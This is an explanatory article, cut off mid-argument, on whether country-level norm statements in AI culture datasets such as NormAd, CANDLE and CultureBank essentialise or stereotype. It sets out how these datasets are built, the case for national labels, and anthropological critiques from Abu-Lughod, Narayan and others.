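# Essentialism and stereotyping in country-level statements of social norms

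## What country-level norm statements are and how they are made

A country-level norm statement is a sentence or data record that attributes a practice or rule to the people of a whole country, such as "Japanese diners do not tip" or "Indonesians put a present aside and open it later." Guidebooks and business etiquette courses have used such statements for decades. More recently, researchers in natural language processing have collected thousands of them to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on how manners differ around the world. Critics object that these statements hide differences of region, class, religion and generation, and that they can become stereotypes. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on what the statements contain and how people produce them.

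### One record, taken apart

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set of about 2,600 short social situations from 75 countries. In one record, labelled Egypt, Michael is at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house and eagerly empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The question is whether this is acceptable, and the correct answer is "No". The record also includes an abstract value, respect for the host's effort, and a "rule of thumb" that it is correct to leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation.

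The essential parts are a group label (Egypt), a behaviour (finishing the food) and a judgement (unacceptable). The statement leaves out whether the rule holds both in Cairo and in a southern village, at both a family lunch and a formal dinner, and for both an old friend and a stranger. It also gives no date, no informant and no figure for how many Egyptians would mind an empty plate. Place names were deliberately kept out of the situations, so only the label ties Michael's dinner to Egypt.

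The rule comes from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian online guide to the customs of migrants' home countries. On its page *Egyptian Culture*, Scroope advises the reader to leave a small amount of food at the end of the meal, because this compliments the host for providing so well. The advice does not imply that an empty plate gives offence, and the same page says that taking a second helping is also a compliment. But the design of the test set required violations. For each country and topic, Rao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4-turbo write three situations that follow the local norms, three that break them and three neutral ones. The resulting answer key treats leaving food as an obligation, although the guide describes it only as a compliment.

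Other lines on the Egyptian page are qualified. Egyptians "generally" have a relaxed attitude towards time and "tend to" cook lavishly for guests, and the rule against walking in front of someone at prayer applies if that person is Muslim. The line about the plate has no such qualification, so the researchers did not remove one.

### Whose expectations make a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most widely used modern account of social norms, which defines the term more narrowly than everyday usage does. On her account, a rule is a social norm for a person if she prefers to follow it on condition that she believes enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and enough of them think she ought to follow it, and may disapprove if she does not (a normative expectation). These other people are her reference group, the people whose behaviour and expectations matter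 to her for that particular rule. This dependence on others' expectations distinguishes a social norm from a habit, such as carrying an umbrella when it rains, and from a moral conviction, which she would act on whatever others did.

Michael's reference group is the people around Tom's table, and perhaps the wider circle in which Tom's family gives dinners. He might well have different expectations at his employer's house. A country can also be a reference group, most plausibly among strangers in public, who have little else on which to base their expectations. But the datasets include other kinds of reference group too. In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) collected statements about 14 religions and 100 occupations as well as countries, including statements about lawyers wearing suits and Germans at beer festivals. Scroope's rule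 about prayer also applies to a religion with followers in many countries.

Work on language technology mostly uses a looser notion of norms. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey of 127 publications, treat norms and morals together as rules or principles that govern behaviour and everyday reasoning. They also observe that the field often overlooks the distinction between descriptive morality (the code a group holds) and normative morality (the code people ought to hold). In Bicchieri's terms, a typical record documents neither kind of expectation. It states that people do something, or that something is correct, but not whether anyone would object if a person did otherwise.

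### Generics, stereotypes and two kinds of essentialism

Most country-level norm statements are what linguists call generics, generalisations that give no quantity and tolerate exceptions, such as "Italians drink espresso". Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* show that generics do not behave like sentences with "all", "most" or "usually". Speakers accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine humans in ten are. "Books are paperbacks" is false, yet "books are usually paperbacks" is true. Readers therefore cannot infer from "Egyptians leave food on the plate" what percentage of Egyptians do so. Speakers might accept the statement if nearly all Egyptians did, or perhaps if a conspicuous minority did and hardly anyone elsewhere did.

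Generics can also be ambiguous about their subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific", which can be a claim about typhoons (they come from this area) or about the area (typhoons occur there). "In Egypt, people leave food on the plate" is ambiguous in the same way. It can describe Egyptians anywhere, including an Egyptian dining in Sydney, or anyone dining in Egypt, including an Australian in Cairo. A record with a single country field doesn't show which reading is meant.

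A stereotype is a widely held association between a group and a trait, whether or not it is accurate. German punctuality is a stereotype because many people associate Germans with being on time, regardless of how often Germans actually are. A norm record can therefore match a stereotype and be accurate, or be wrong without matching one because few people hold the association it describes.

"Essentialism" has two senses that are easily confused. *Psychological essentialism* is the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature that explains what they do, for example that Egyptians leave food because that is how Egyptians are. *Anthropological essentialism* is the fault of describing a culture as bounded, uniform and unchanging. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, have this second sense in mind when they report that some anthropologists abandoned the concept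 of culture altogether as "essentializing and othering". Either kind can occur without the other. A spreadsheet with one row per country is essentialist in the anthropological sense even if everyone who uses it attributes manners to upbringing. A man who thinks Sicilians are hot-blooded by nature and Milanese cold is a psychological essentialist, even though he recognises regional variation. The two also require different evidence. Finding out whether a sentence encourages the psychological belief takes experiments on readers, while comparing records with data on variation inside a country can reveal the descriptive fault.

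### How people produce the statements

Zhou and colleagues examined 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a cultural proxy, a measurable label that stands in for culture. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 320 dataset papers by their method of obtaining material. The material came from human contributors, existing text, social-science surveys and theories, and machine generation, usually in combination. Each method discards variation at a different step.

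The Cultural Atlas is a carefully made expert guide that the broadcaster SBS, International Education Services and Multicultural NSW launched in 2016 to inform the Australian public. According to its *About* page, it is organised by country because Australian government records sort the overseas-born population that way, and the editors attach a profile to each migrant population in those records. Taiwan and Hong Kong have their own profiles because the government counts their migrants separately. Profiles are published in order of the size of each migrant population in Australia, according to the *FAQ*. For each profile, researchers start from existing sources, interview community members, revise the text, send it to community members and academics for review, and submit it to SBS for approval, according to the *Our Process* page. After publication, they check comments from the public.

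An etiquette entry in the finished profile consists of a country, a heading such as "Eating", and a line of advice. Much of the variation within the country is lost before anyone writes that line, because most contributors live in Australia and know best the background of people who emigrated. The editors then describe dominant practices. They ask readers to treat a profile as a picture of the surroundings that a first-generation migrant probably knows, and not to form expectations of an individual from it. They also note that where a religious minority supplies many of the migrants to Australia, its customs may get more space than its share of the home population would justify.

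A NormAd record has no field for these warnings, although Rao and colleagues concede that no single source represents a culture completely. Their quality checks do not restore the lost variation. They asked crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India to examine 300 records and judge, among other things, whether the rule of thumb follows from the Atlas and whether the label follows from the rule. On average, the workers endorsed the checks 84.2% of the time. This is decent evidence that the records copy the Atlas faithfully, but it is not evidence about what Egyptians, for example, think of empty plates.

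Text mining uses a large volume of text instead of the guide's interviews. Nguyen and colleagues built CANDLE, a collection of more than a million sentences, from a cleaned crawl of the English-language web. Each record consists of a subject, a "facet" of culture such as food or clothing, and a sentence. For countries and food, they started with 8 billion sentences, of which 300 million mention a country. Grammatical rules then keep only the generic ones, about 13 million. For example, the rules keep "Germans like their currywurst" but discard "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". The discarded sentences contain most of the evidence about who saw what, and where. A classifier picks out 769,000 sentences about food, software groups sentences of similar meaning into 42,000 clusters, and the language model GPT-3 writes one summary sentence for each cluster. Ranking and a final filter leave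 8,800 clusters.

The ranking determines how a country appears, and one of its four components is distinctiveness. To compute it, Nguyen and colleagues divide the number of sentences in all clusters on a facet by the number in clusters that make a similar claim about any country, then take the logarithm and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. In an invented example with 200,000 sentences about food, a claim found in 200 of them gets a ratio of 1,000, and a claim found in 20,000 gets a ratio of 10. A habit that many countries share therefore scores lower for each of them. For China and clothing, the examples Nguyen and colleagues give from CANDLE include red for brides, white for funerals and yellow for the emperors of antiquity. Jeans, T-shirts and winter coats appear only in their comparison set, as examples of sentences that are not specific to China. This scoring is sensible for telling countries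 apart, and Nguyen and colleagues did test their data with a game of guessing the country from five sentences, but it gives a badly skewed description of what people in China wear.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to fix part of this with *CultureBank*. They argued that earlier collections state cultural facts too assertively, and built theirs from what people wrote about their own experiences on TikTok and, later, Reddit. Each record has eleven fields, including cultural group, context, actor, recipient, relation, behaviour and agreement. Groups can be smaller than a country (Californians) or cut across countries (international students), and the separate context field lets a record describe Americans in France. The records are more detailed than CANDLE's.

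The process still loses variation at several steps. The 720,000 TikTok comments, all in English, came from posts tagged "#culturaldifference" or "#cultureshock", so they favour behaviour that surprised someone. Shi and colleagues instruct the extraction model to exclude behaviour common to many cultures. Software then groups similar comments, at least five to a group, and a language model summarises each group under the instruction to include "only the dominating opinion" where comments conflict. The only remaining record of disagreement is the share of comments that agree. This share measures agreement among commenters, who may be locals, emigrants or tourists, and not among the population. Its meaning is also unclear, because Shi and colleagues describe it as agreement with the statement, but the prompt they print is about whether the comment treats the behaviour as a norm or a taboo. In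 one of their tests, they convert the share to a yes or no, counting only values above 0.5 as yes. The statement that tipping "is not common or expected" among Australians has an agreement of exactly 0.5, so under that rule an even split counts as "no".

Language models can also write the statements themselves. As a comparison for CANDLE, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 20 short sentences about notable food, drinks, clothing and so on in each of 196 countries and 14 religions. They repeated this ten times and collected 188,061 distinct sentences. Crowdworkers rated a sample about as plausible as sentences from CANDLE, though less distinctive. The records have the same fields as before but no source pages, so readers can't check where a sentence came from or whether it rests on many sources or one. Any variation in the training text is no longer visible, and Nguyen and colleagues did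 not prompt for it; they named a country and asked what was notable there. Later projects ask for more structure. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes a graph of if–then chains of actions, intentions and consequences, extracted from language models.

Mixed methods are common. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract individual norms from the Cultural Atlas profiles of 75 countries, then write a scenario and two possible answers for each norm, one of them correct. The resulting dataset, CultureLens, has 9,261 records. It relies on the same single Australian guide as NormAd, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

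The remaining method is to ask people from the country itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe an early example by Acharya and co-workers, who asked crowdworkers in the United States and India about rituals such as birthdays and weddings. The collection has 225 records, each linking a country to an answer through one of a few fixed relations. CultureNLI, which Shi and colleagues use as a test, contains pairs of sentences labeled separately by American and Indian annotators. Local answers avoid the outsider's view, but recruitment limits who answers (online crowdworkers don't represent India well), the list of questions limits the topics, and a single label per country removes the minority answer. A nine-to-six split among Indian annotators would be recorded the same way as agreement among all fifteen. Zhou and colleagues note that some dataset creators worry about the opposite error, in which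 one annotator's personal taste enters the data as a cultural fact.

### What the records are for

Developers train models on some of these collections. Shi and colleagues trained models further on 9,402 CultureBank records, and one of them, Mixtral, then gave answers slightly closer to those in national opinion surveys, with its similarity score rising from 79.5 to 81.8. Developers use other collections for retrieval, in which software looks up relevant records and adds them to the user's question. When Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the two closest CANDLE sentences with each of 500 quiz questions about culture, it answered 81.4% correctly, up from 77.0%. Both gains are modest, and the models are now several generations old.

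Benchmarks, which are fixed tests with answer keys, rely more heavily on each single record than other uses do. NormAd allows three answers, but none of them means that Egyptians differ on a norm. "Neutral" means that the situation neither follows nor breaks the norm. Arif and colleagues write that they treat their norms as preferences rather than universal truths because people within a country vary, and in their record on feedback at work in Thailand, people "generally" avoid direct criticism. The word "generally" is missing from the answer key, where the correct answer is that the person should point out a colleague's errors indirectly. In the two-option version of the test, a model cannot answer that it depends on who the colleagues are.

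## The case for keeping the country as the unit

Many researchers who build these datasets know that countries are not uniform. In 28% of the papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, they concede that their labels are too coarse to capture variation within a group. Five arguments support using the country anyway, and they rest on different facts. For instance, a reader can doubt that nations have cultures and still think that a chatbot should use a person's country when it has no other information about them.

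### Shared institutions

People who live in the same state have much in common. Children follow a national curriculum in one or a few official languages, and adults obey the same laws, deal with the same government offices and often follow the same news. Some norms, such as how pupils address a teacher, come almost directly from these institutions. Defenders of the country as a unit make the broader claim that living under one state also makes people's values more alike.

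The psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose surveys made national culture a standard variable in management research, treated culture as a "collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group from another. For national culture, that group is the nation, as BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* explains. *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) tested whether nations really differ in this way by comparing regions within countries, using answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. Regions in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the English-speaking world tended to form homogeneous and distinct national clusters, according to the summary in *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013), which extends the analysis to Europe. If borders meant little, regions would often resemble their neighbours across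 the border more than distant regions of their own country.

*On "Nationology"* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory to go with the clusters. It compares national culture to a gravitational field that draws individuals towards the nation's central tendency, while subcultures exert forces of their own. It argues that critics who point to differences between individuals are not addressing culture, which is by definition collective. Averaging over many people removes the random part of each person's answer, an effect the paper calls the "miracle of aggregation".

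Averaging many people's answers can reveal a real difference between countries that is nearly useless for guessing what one person thinks. Suppose people in two countries answer a question on a ten-point scale, and the averages are 5.0 and 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each country. With 1,000 respondents per country, the standard error of each average is 2.5/√1000, or about 0.08, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. But if the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the other only about 56% of the time. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, accept this distinction between countries and individuals, and treat the comparison of societies and the study of individual minds as separate traditions with different goals.

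But averaging removes only random variation. If city dwellers answer 8 and villagers answer 2, the average of 5 describes neither group, no matter how many people the survey reaches. The argument therefore holds only if most variation inside a country is noise, or is at least weaker than whatever draws answers towards the national average. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* reports that about 80% of variation in cultural values is within countries. The clusters also do not show what causes them, because regions of one country usually share a language, a level of wealth and a school system, and any of these could make their answers similar.

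Africa is a hard test for using the country as the unit, because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for the people living there. Van Pinxteren, who reexamined Minkov and Hofstede's claim for the continent, notes that decades of nation building must still have had some effect, and asks whether ethnolinguistic groups now matter more than nations. Minkov and Hofstede's analysis covered seven countries south of the Sahara and compared administrative regions. A region can contain several language groups, so its average may hide the differences between them.

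Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) have since applied the question to 60 Russian regions in *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* They argue that differences within a country matter for political and business decisions, but that researchers need a method to show that these differences are real. It is fair to ask this of anyone who wants to replace the country with a smaller unit. The same requirement applies to country-level norm statements, because the evidence for national clusters concerns values, and people who give similar answers about values do not necessarily share a rule about empty plates.

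### Clusters without sharp borders

In *Writing for Culture* (1999), the anthropologist Christoph Brumann defended the concept of culture against colleagues who wanted to abandon it. He argued that people never share learned routines perfectly, but the routines are not randomly distributed either. "Culture" is a convenient name for the clusters of common concepts, emotions and practices that arise when people interact regularly. A cluster can exist even if no single practice is common to all its members.

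The table below illustrates the idea with six invented people.

| Person | Bows in greeting | Takes shoes off indoors | Opens presents later | Kisses in greeting | Arrives late for dinner | Drinks espresso after meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Omar | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Lena | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Paul | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
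| Ines | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Karl | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

No single practice is common to Ruth, Omar and Lena, or to Paul, Ines and Karl. The groups also overlap, since Paul takes his shoes off and Omar drinks espresso. Still, two people from the same group match on an average of 3.3 of the six practices, compared with 2.2 for two people from different groups. If an observer says that the first group opens presents later, that is true of two of its three members and of nobody in the second group.

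In his encyclopedia entry *Culture*, Brumann (2026) restates the defence with a simpler example: most Japanese greet each other differently from most Italians, and without the word "culture" there would be no general label for this. He concedes that the sceptics largely won and that anthropologists are now much less likely to speak of specific cultures.

Brumann's defence supports country-level statements only where the clusters follow national borders, and whether they do depends on which practices one looks at. Sorting the six people by shoes alone, for example, would put Paul with Ruth and Lena. Brumann accepts that most people absorb a national culture from school, language and food, along with whatever uniformity the state has imposed. But he insists that culture is not the same as ethnicity or identity, and he gives examples of culture shared across borders. Urban planners he met in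 Kyoto knew more about German planning law than he did, although he is German and some of them had never been to Germany. He also describes culture as a toolbox that rarely holds just one response to a situation, whereas a norm record normally gives only one.

Brumann recommends cultural consensus analysis as a way to check whether a cluster exists. Cognitive anthropologists developed the method, which measures how strongly members of a group agree about a topic. It separates shared ideas from individual quirks and identifies the people whose answers are closest to the consensus. Researchers have also extended it to detect several competing models within one society. Applied to a norm dataset, it could show whether "Egyptians" is a sensible label for a given rule.

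Agreement among annotators is a rougher check on how widely a country's norms are shared. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test for models that interpret video, built from 15-second clips of four American and four Chinese television shows. Google's Gemini model proposed a norm for each scene and labelled whether the characters followed it, and three annotators from the relevant country then corrected the draft. All three agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones. This is weak evidence that Chinese norms are less widely shared, because the Chinese drafts needed about twice as much correction and annotators could differ over how to describe a scene as well as over the norm. When they did agree on which norm was at stake, they mostly agreed on whether the characters had followed it. Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge that three people cannot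 represent either country.

### A default that better information overrides

People routinely reason with generalisations that have exceptions. They assume that Tweety can fly when they hear that Tweety is a bird, then drop that assumption when they learn that Tweety is a penguin, while still believing that birds fly. Dataset authors often want readers to treat their norms the same way. Arif and colleagues, for example, call theirs preferences. In one of their records, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should set aside to open later. If the host's children are already tearing at the paper, a sensible guest no longer expects the host to wait, but the general norm is still useful to know.

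This defence is in tension with another warning from dataset authors. Varimalla and colleagues caution users against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about an individual from the average of their group. A default is such an inference, although a provisional one. It is reasonable when nearly everyone in the group follows the norm, but little better than chance when the split is close to the 56% in the earlier example. Most records omit the share of people who follow the norm, so users usually cannot tell which kind of default they have.

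Models also need to set aside the country default for the right reasons. Arif and colleagues asked three openly available models to give advice in their own words. When the prompt named only the country, between 58% and 75% of the answers matched the documented norm, depending on the model. When the prompt also stated a norm that contradicted the documented one, the share fell to between 16% and 43%. The models therefore do abandon a country's norm when told otherwise, but the contradictory norms were false. Arif and colleagues conclude that the models responded to how a norm was presented and not to whether it was true.

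Further training with such examples raised the share of matching answers under a false norm to between 85% and 93%. This protects a model from false information, but it may also make the default harder to override when a user's information is correct. A user might truthfully report that her colleagues in Bangkok prefer blunt criticism, and a model trained to resist departures from the Thai norm might still advise her to be indirect. The test includes no such cases, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell a real exception from an error.

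### When the country is all anyone knows

A company that runs a chatbot may know a user's country from an account or a phone's settings, but not the user's class, religion or region. Dataset builders face a similar shortage. Varimalla and colleagues write that a lack of data forced them to treat the United States and China as monolithic, and they offer their benchmark as a "practical starting point". National labels also make it feasible to cover many places at once. Even so, 40% of the papers surveyed by Zhou and colleagues list limited coverage of cultures as a weakness, the problem they mention most often. Replacing each country with ten subgroups would multiply the work and would probably leave out the countries with the least data.

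A model that isn't told the country falls back on default norms, which Arif and colleagues found to be those of English-speaking countries, so leaving the country out does not make the model neutral. On this argument, a country-level statement can be inaccurate for some people as long as it is a better guide than the model's default. Suppose 60% of hosts in some country set presents aside and 40% open them at once. Advice based on the majority custom would be wrong for 40% of hosts, compared with 60% for advice based on the opposite custom.

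The benefit of using a country's norms depends on how much harm each mistake does, as well as how often mistakes occur. If opening a present early embarrasses people and leaving it closed bothers nobody, advising people to wait may be better even where most hosts open presents at once. The country must also be the relevant one, and a phone's location in Sydney doesn't show whether its owner or the hosts grew up in Cairo. The evidence that naming a country helps is also limited because Arif and colleagues score answers by how closely they match the Cultural Atlas, not by whether they please the people at the party.

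Unlike a guidebook, a chatbot advising someone on how to behave at a dinner can first ask who the hosts are. The practical argument for keeping the country as the unit is therefore strongest where asking would be impossible or annoying, for example when software has to translate an invitation in one pass.

### Localisation instead of cultural understanding

Zhou and colleagues criticise much of this work, but they propose a use for coarse labels that avoids some of the problems. They suggest that many projects should aim for localisation, the ordinary adaptation of a product to a market, instead of general cultural competence. Software companies could translate menus and buttons long before machine translation worked well because each program needed only a limited amount of text in a limited number of languages. A website that offers "Spanish" rarely lets visitors choose a regional variety.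 Offering only one variety favours some speakers over others, and Zhou and colleagues think it better for developers to make such choices openly.

Applied to norms, the proposal requires a developer to settle the product's purpose, audience and setting before collecting any records. The purpose limits how much cultural knowledge the product needs, the audience determines which groups it must serve, and the setting determines whether and how far it should adapt. A recipe app can suggest local substitutes for an ingredient with little risk, but a health service may do better to ask patients about their habits than to assume them from a label, since a wrong guess could stigmatise someone.

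Under these conditions, a country label can be a legitimate engineering choice. An image generator can use one to show the local currency without assuming anything about the people who live there. But stating the purpose can also show that another category would work better. For a health chatbot, Zhou and colleagues suggest, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality and would be more useful to the developer. Similarly, an assistant that avoids suggesting food forbidden by a user's religion requires information about that religion, which nationality does not reliably indicate.

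Zhou and colleagues argue this in a position paper and do not test it on a product. Their argument is most convincing for products with a narrow purpose, where a developer can check whether the chosen labels serve the product's users. NormAd's records about dinner parties and presents have no named audience or application, and a general-purpose chatbot has to answer anyone about almost anything. The chatbot's developers cannot justify a country label by a limited purpose, so they have to rely on the other arguments.

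## The case that such statements essentialise

Defenders of country-level statements see a national label as a rough tool that often works well enough. Critics object to the statements themselves, usually under the word "essentialism", which covers at least five complaints. One such statement is that Egyptians leave a little food on the plate. Egyptians may differ over this more than the statement implies. The custom may have faded since somebody wrote it down. It may be just as common in Libya, or absent in Aswan. A foreigner may have picked it out because it looked odd, and the Egyptian who confirmed it may have given one side of a local argument. Any of these complaints can be true when the others are false, and they need different evidence.

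### Uniform and timeless peoples

The best-known statement of the complaints about uniformity and time is "Writing Against Culture", a 1991 essay by the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod. In its Spanish edition, *Escribir contra la cultura* (2012), she criticises a kind of generalisation that anthropologists often make, such as the claim that the Bongo-Bongo, a made-up people, are polygamous. To make such a claim, a researcher talks to a limited number of people and writes up what they have in common. This leaves out their doubts, quarrels and changes of mind, so the result looks like the settled custom of a single group, "the Nuer" or "the Balinese". Abu-Lughod argues that such claims make a people seem homogeneous, coherent and timeless.

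Abu-Lughod's own fieldwork shows how much such statements can omit. She worked among the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin people of Egypt's Western Desert, whom any dataset would list under "Egypt". The same individuals spoke of honour and modesty in some settings and recited poetry about vulnerability and attachment in others. People attributed one accidental death to stupidity, the actions of relatives, the evil eye, fate and the will of God. It was mainly men who spoke of God's will and women who performed ritual laments, and she thinks this division helped to justify men's power. A statement that the Awlad 'Ali accept death as God's will would reflect what some informants said but omit most of this.

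Presenting a norm as uniform and presenting it as timeless are separate faults, so a record broken down by group still needs a date. A rule can hold in every Egyptian household today and be gone in twenty years, while a country can stay divided over a rule in the same way for a century. The objection to timelessness is also political. Abu-Lughod reports the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai's argument that the idea of "a culture" confines non-Western people to one place and period, while Westerners take their own travel and history for granted.

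Taken strictly, Abu-Lughod's objection applies to much more than country labels. She also distrusts generalisations about Bedouin, a far smaller group than Egyptians. She would rather write about one man and his three wives in a community she had known for ten years, and show how they argue over and live with what outsiders call polygamy. No dataset of norms could meet that standard. But she hopes such accounts will complement other kinds of anthropology, not replace them, and Brumann's reply that practices do cluster, however imperfectly, still holds.

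In "What's Wrong with Essentialism?" (2010), the political theorist Anne Phillips distinguishes four things called essentialism: attributing a trait to every member of a category, treating the trait as natural to the category, speaking of the category as a single political actor, and policing membership, so that anyone without the trait counts as less than a real member. She thinks the problem is sometimes one of degree, so a blanket ban would be a mistake. The sentence about the plate attributes a trait to a whole category, but loosely, because a generic statement allows exceptions, and it makes no claim about the nature of Egyptians. An answer key that marks an empty plate as unacceptable in Egypt comes closer to policing, because it doesn't allow for Egyptians who think otherwise.

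### Borders mistaken for cultures

The anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson wrote in a 1997 book that their discipline used to picture the world as a mosaic of separate cultures. This picture was convenient because it let a fieldworker mark off an object of study, such as "Hopi culture", and let theorists generalise by comparing many such objects as independent cases. A spreadsheet with one row per country divides the world in the same way and is convenient for the same reasons.

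In 1992, the two had already questioned whether nations are cultural units. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, summarise their argument that politics creates nation states, through colonial history, movement across borders and shifting economies, and that customs do not necessarily follow national borders.

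A country-level statement can mislead about borders even if it is true of everyone in the country. Suppose every household in Egypt, Libya and Sudan left food on the plate. "Egyptians leave food on the plate" would have no exceptions, but it would mislead anyone who thought the habit set Egypt apart. Correcting that impression would require comparing Egypt with its neighbours, not dividing Egyptians into smaller groups. The cluster studies make cross-border comparisons for values and often find that regions of one country resemble each other, so critics of statements about values have to address this evidence. Neither side offers such a comparison for table manners.

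Some datasets would be better if they distinguished between countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise SeaExam, a test on Southeast Asia, for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE for treating Arabic as a stand-in for "Middle Eastern culture".

### The view from outside

Abu-Lughod also objects that general statements about a community come from someone who seems to stand apart from it, and that they widen the distance between the writer and the people described. She writes, "Culture is the essential tool for making other" (quoted in Sheedy's 2023 profile, *Lila Abu-Lughod*). Keesing makes a related argument in *Theories of Culture Revisited*, that European social thought needs a radically different Other and anthropology would have invented one if none had existed. Chandra Talpade Mohanty argues in *Under Western Eyes* that Western feminists assumed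 male dominance took the same form everywhere, and so wrote about women in poorer countries as though a uniform "Third World Difference" explained their lives.

This complaint is more about which statements are collected than whether they are true. A collection can make a people look strange even if every statement in it is accurate, because it leaves out what they do like everyone else. Two of the mining projects selected for difference by design. CANDLE ranks claims partly by distinctiveness, and CultureBank started from posts tagged as culture shock.

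Abu-Lughod's essay complicates the case for having insiders write the records. She pays special attention to "halfies", people whose national or cultural identity is mixed through migration, foreign education or parentage, as many of the Cultural Atlas's contributors in Australia probably are. They are accountable to both communities and find it harder to write as if they had no standpoint of their own. Yet insiders can essentialise too. Her examples of what she calls reverse Orientalism include the Gandhian appeal to the greater spirituality of Hindu India against the materialism of the West. Locals make this appeal with pride, but it is as sweeping as any claim in a colonial handbook. Using local authors therefore answers the objection that outsiders write the records, but may not answer the objection that the records treat a country's people as uniform.

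### Whose version of the norm

In *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures*, published by the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws, the philosopher Uma Narayan describes "selective labelling", in which people with social power present the changes they approve of as consistent with their culture and the changes they dislike as loss or betrayal. In an invented example, the elders of a family accept hired wedding halls and video calls as traditional, but call a daughter Western when she refuses the match they have arranged. A researcher who asks that family about their country's marriage customs will probably hear from the elders. Narayan points out that people often treat the dominant rules for women as central to a cultural identity, so feminists who challenge those rules appear to betray their culture.

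Good intentions do not prevent essentialism. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), Narayan draws a parallel between essentialism about gender and essentialism about culture. Feminists had learned to distrust claims about "all women", because such claims usually described privileged women. Some then replaced them with equally general claims about the women of each culture. She adds that some forms of cultural relativism, the view that each culture should be judged by its own standards, depend on the same essentialist view of culture. Many builders of norm datasets share the relativist's motive, since they want models to stop treating American manners as universal.

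Volpp argues in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism* that when writers attribute the subordination of minority women to culture, they hide the other forces in those women's lives and how the women act for themselves. Abu-Lughod, in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, likewise warns against letting a simplified image of "the Muslim woman" obscure complicated history and politics.

Better statistics only partly solve this problem. A survey might find that 70% of men and 40% of women in a country endorse a rule, which is much better than a bare assertion, but it doesn't settle whether the rule should be called the country's custom. Still, recording the dominant version is not always a mistake. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on what people expect of one another, and those with the power to disapprove may be the people a visitor has to deal with. A guest needs to know that the elders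 will object, even if half the family thinks them wrong, but it is a mistake to record the elders' expectation as something everyone believes.

### Management training and medicine

Business schools faced these problems long before anyone built a norm dataset for a language model. Courses for managers posted abroad relied on Hofstede's method of scoring whole countries on dimensions such as individualism. Joyce Osland and Allan Bird, in "Beyond Sophisticated Stereotyping" (2000), called the result "sophisticated stereotyping" because the descriptions rest on research and carry no hostility but still reduce a society to a few fixed traits. In their examples, people do the opposite of what the scores predict. Japan scores as averse to uncertainty and the United States as tolerant of it, yet Japanese firms write short contracts with deliberately ambiguous clauses, while American firms try to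 spell out every contingency. The scores may be good averages of survey answers, but a manager can't use them to predict what a contract will look like, because other considerations matter more there.

Zhou and colleagues note that the term "cultural competence" is used mainly in health and social services, which adopted it to reduce inequalities in care and then struggled to define it. In "Anthropology in the Clinic" (2006), the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman and his co-author Peter Benson criticised training that had turned it into lists of traits and of dos and don'ts for each ethnic group. They describe a Mexican father in California who did not bring his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The clinicians assumed that his culture led him to understand the disease differently. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood it very well but had no time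 for the appointments, because he drove a bus for low pay, often on late-night shifts.

Volpp's point about hidden forces also applies in this clinical setting. Even if a list of Mexican beliefs about illness was accurate for most Mexican patients, the clinicians would still have gone wrong, because the list gave them an explanation before they had asked for one. However, these cases were hand-picked, so they show how trait lists can mislead but not how often they do. A manager or doctor with no training at all might do worse.

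### What dataset builders admit

The survey by Zhou and colleagues covers the limitations that authors report in their own work, so it shows which of the five complaints researchers have noticed. Borders and uniformity come up often. Of the 57 papers surveyed, 36% use nationality, and many question that choice, while 28% acknowledge that their labels are too coarse. Time comes up much less often, with 12% mentioning that their data cannot change as culture does. About eight papers (14%) say they may have recorded stereotypes as cultural knowledge.

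The survey has no category for the outsider's view or for contested norms, although some papers raise doubts about their annotators. Its figures also count only the limitations that papers acknowledge. Far more than 12% of the benchmarks are static, since nearly every one is a fixed set of items, but most of the papers do not mention this. Zhou and colleagues offer the survey as an illustration of the field and do not claim it is exhaustive.

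### Whether mined facts can only be stereotypes

The 14% treat stereotypes as contamination that careful filtering might remove. Zhou and colleagues argue that filtering cannot work, because this kind of data consists of stereotypes. Their argument relies on indexicality, a term from linguistics for the way a word or habit points to a social group by association.

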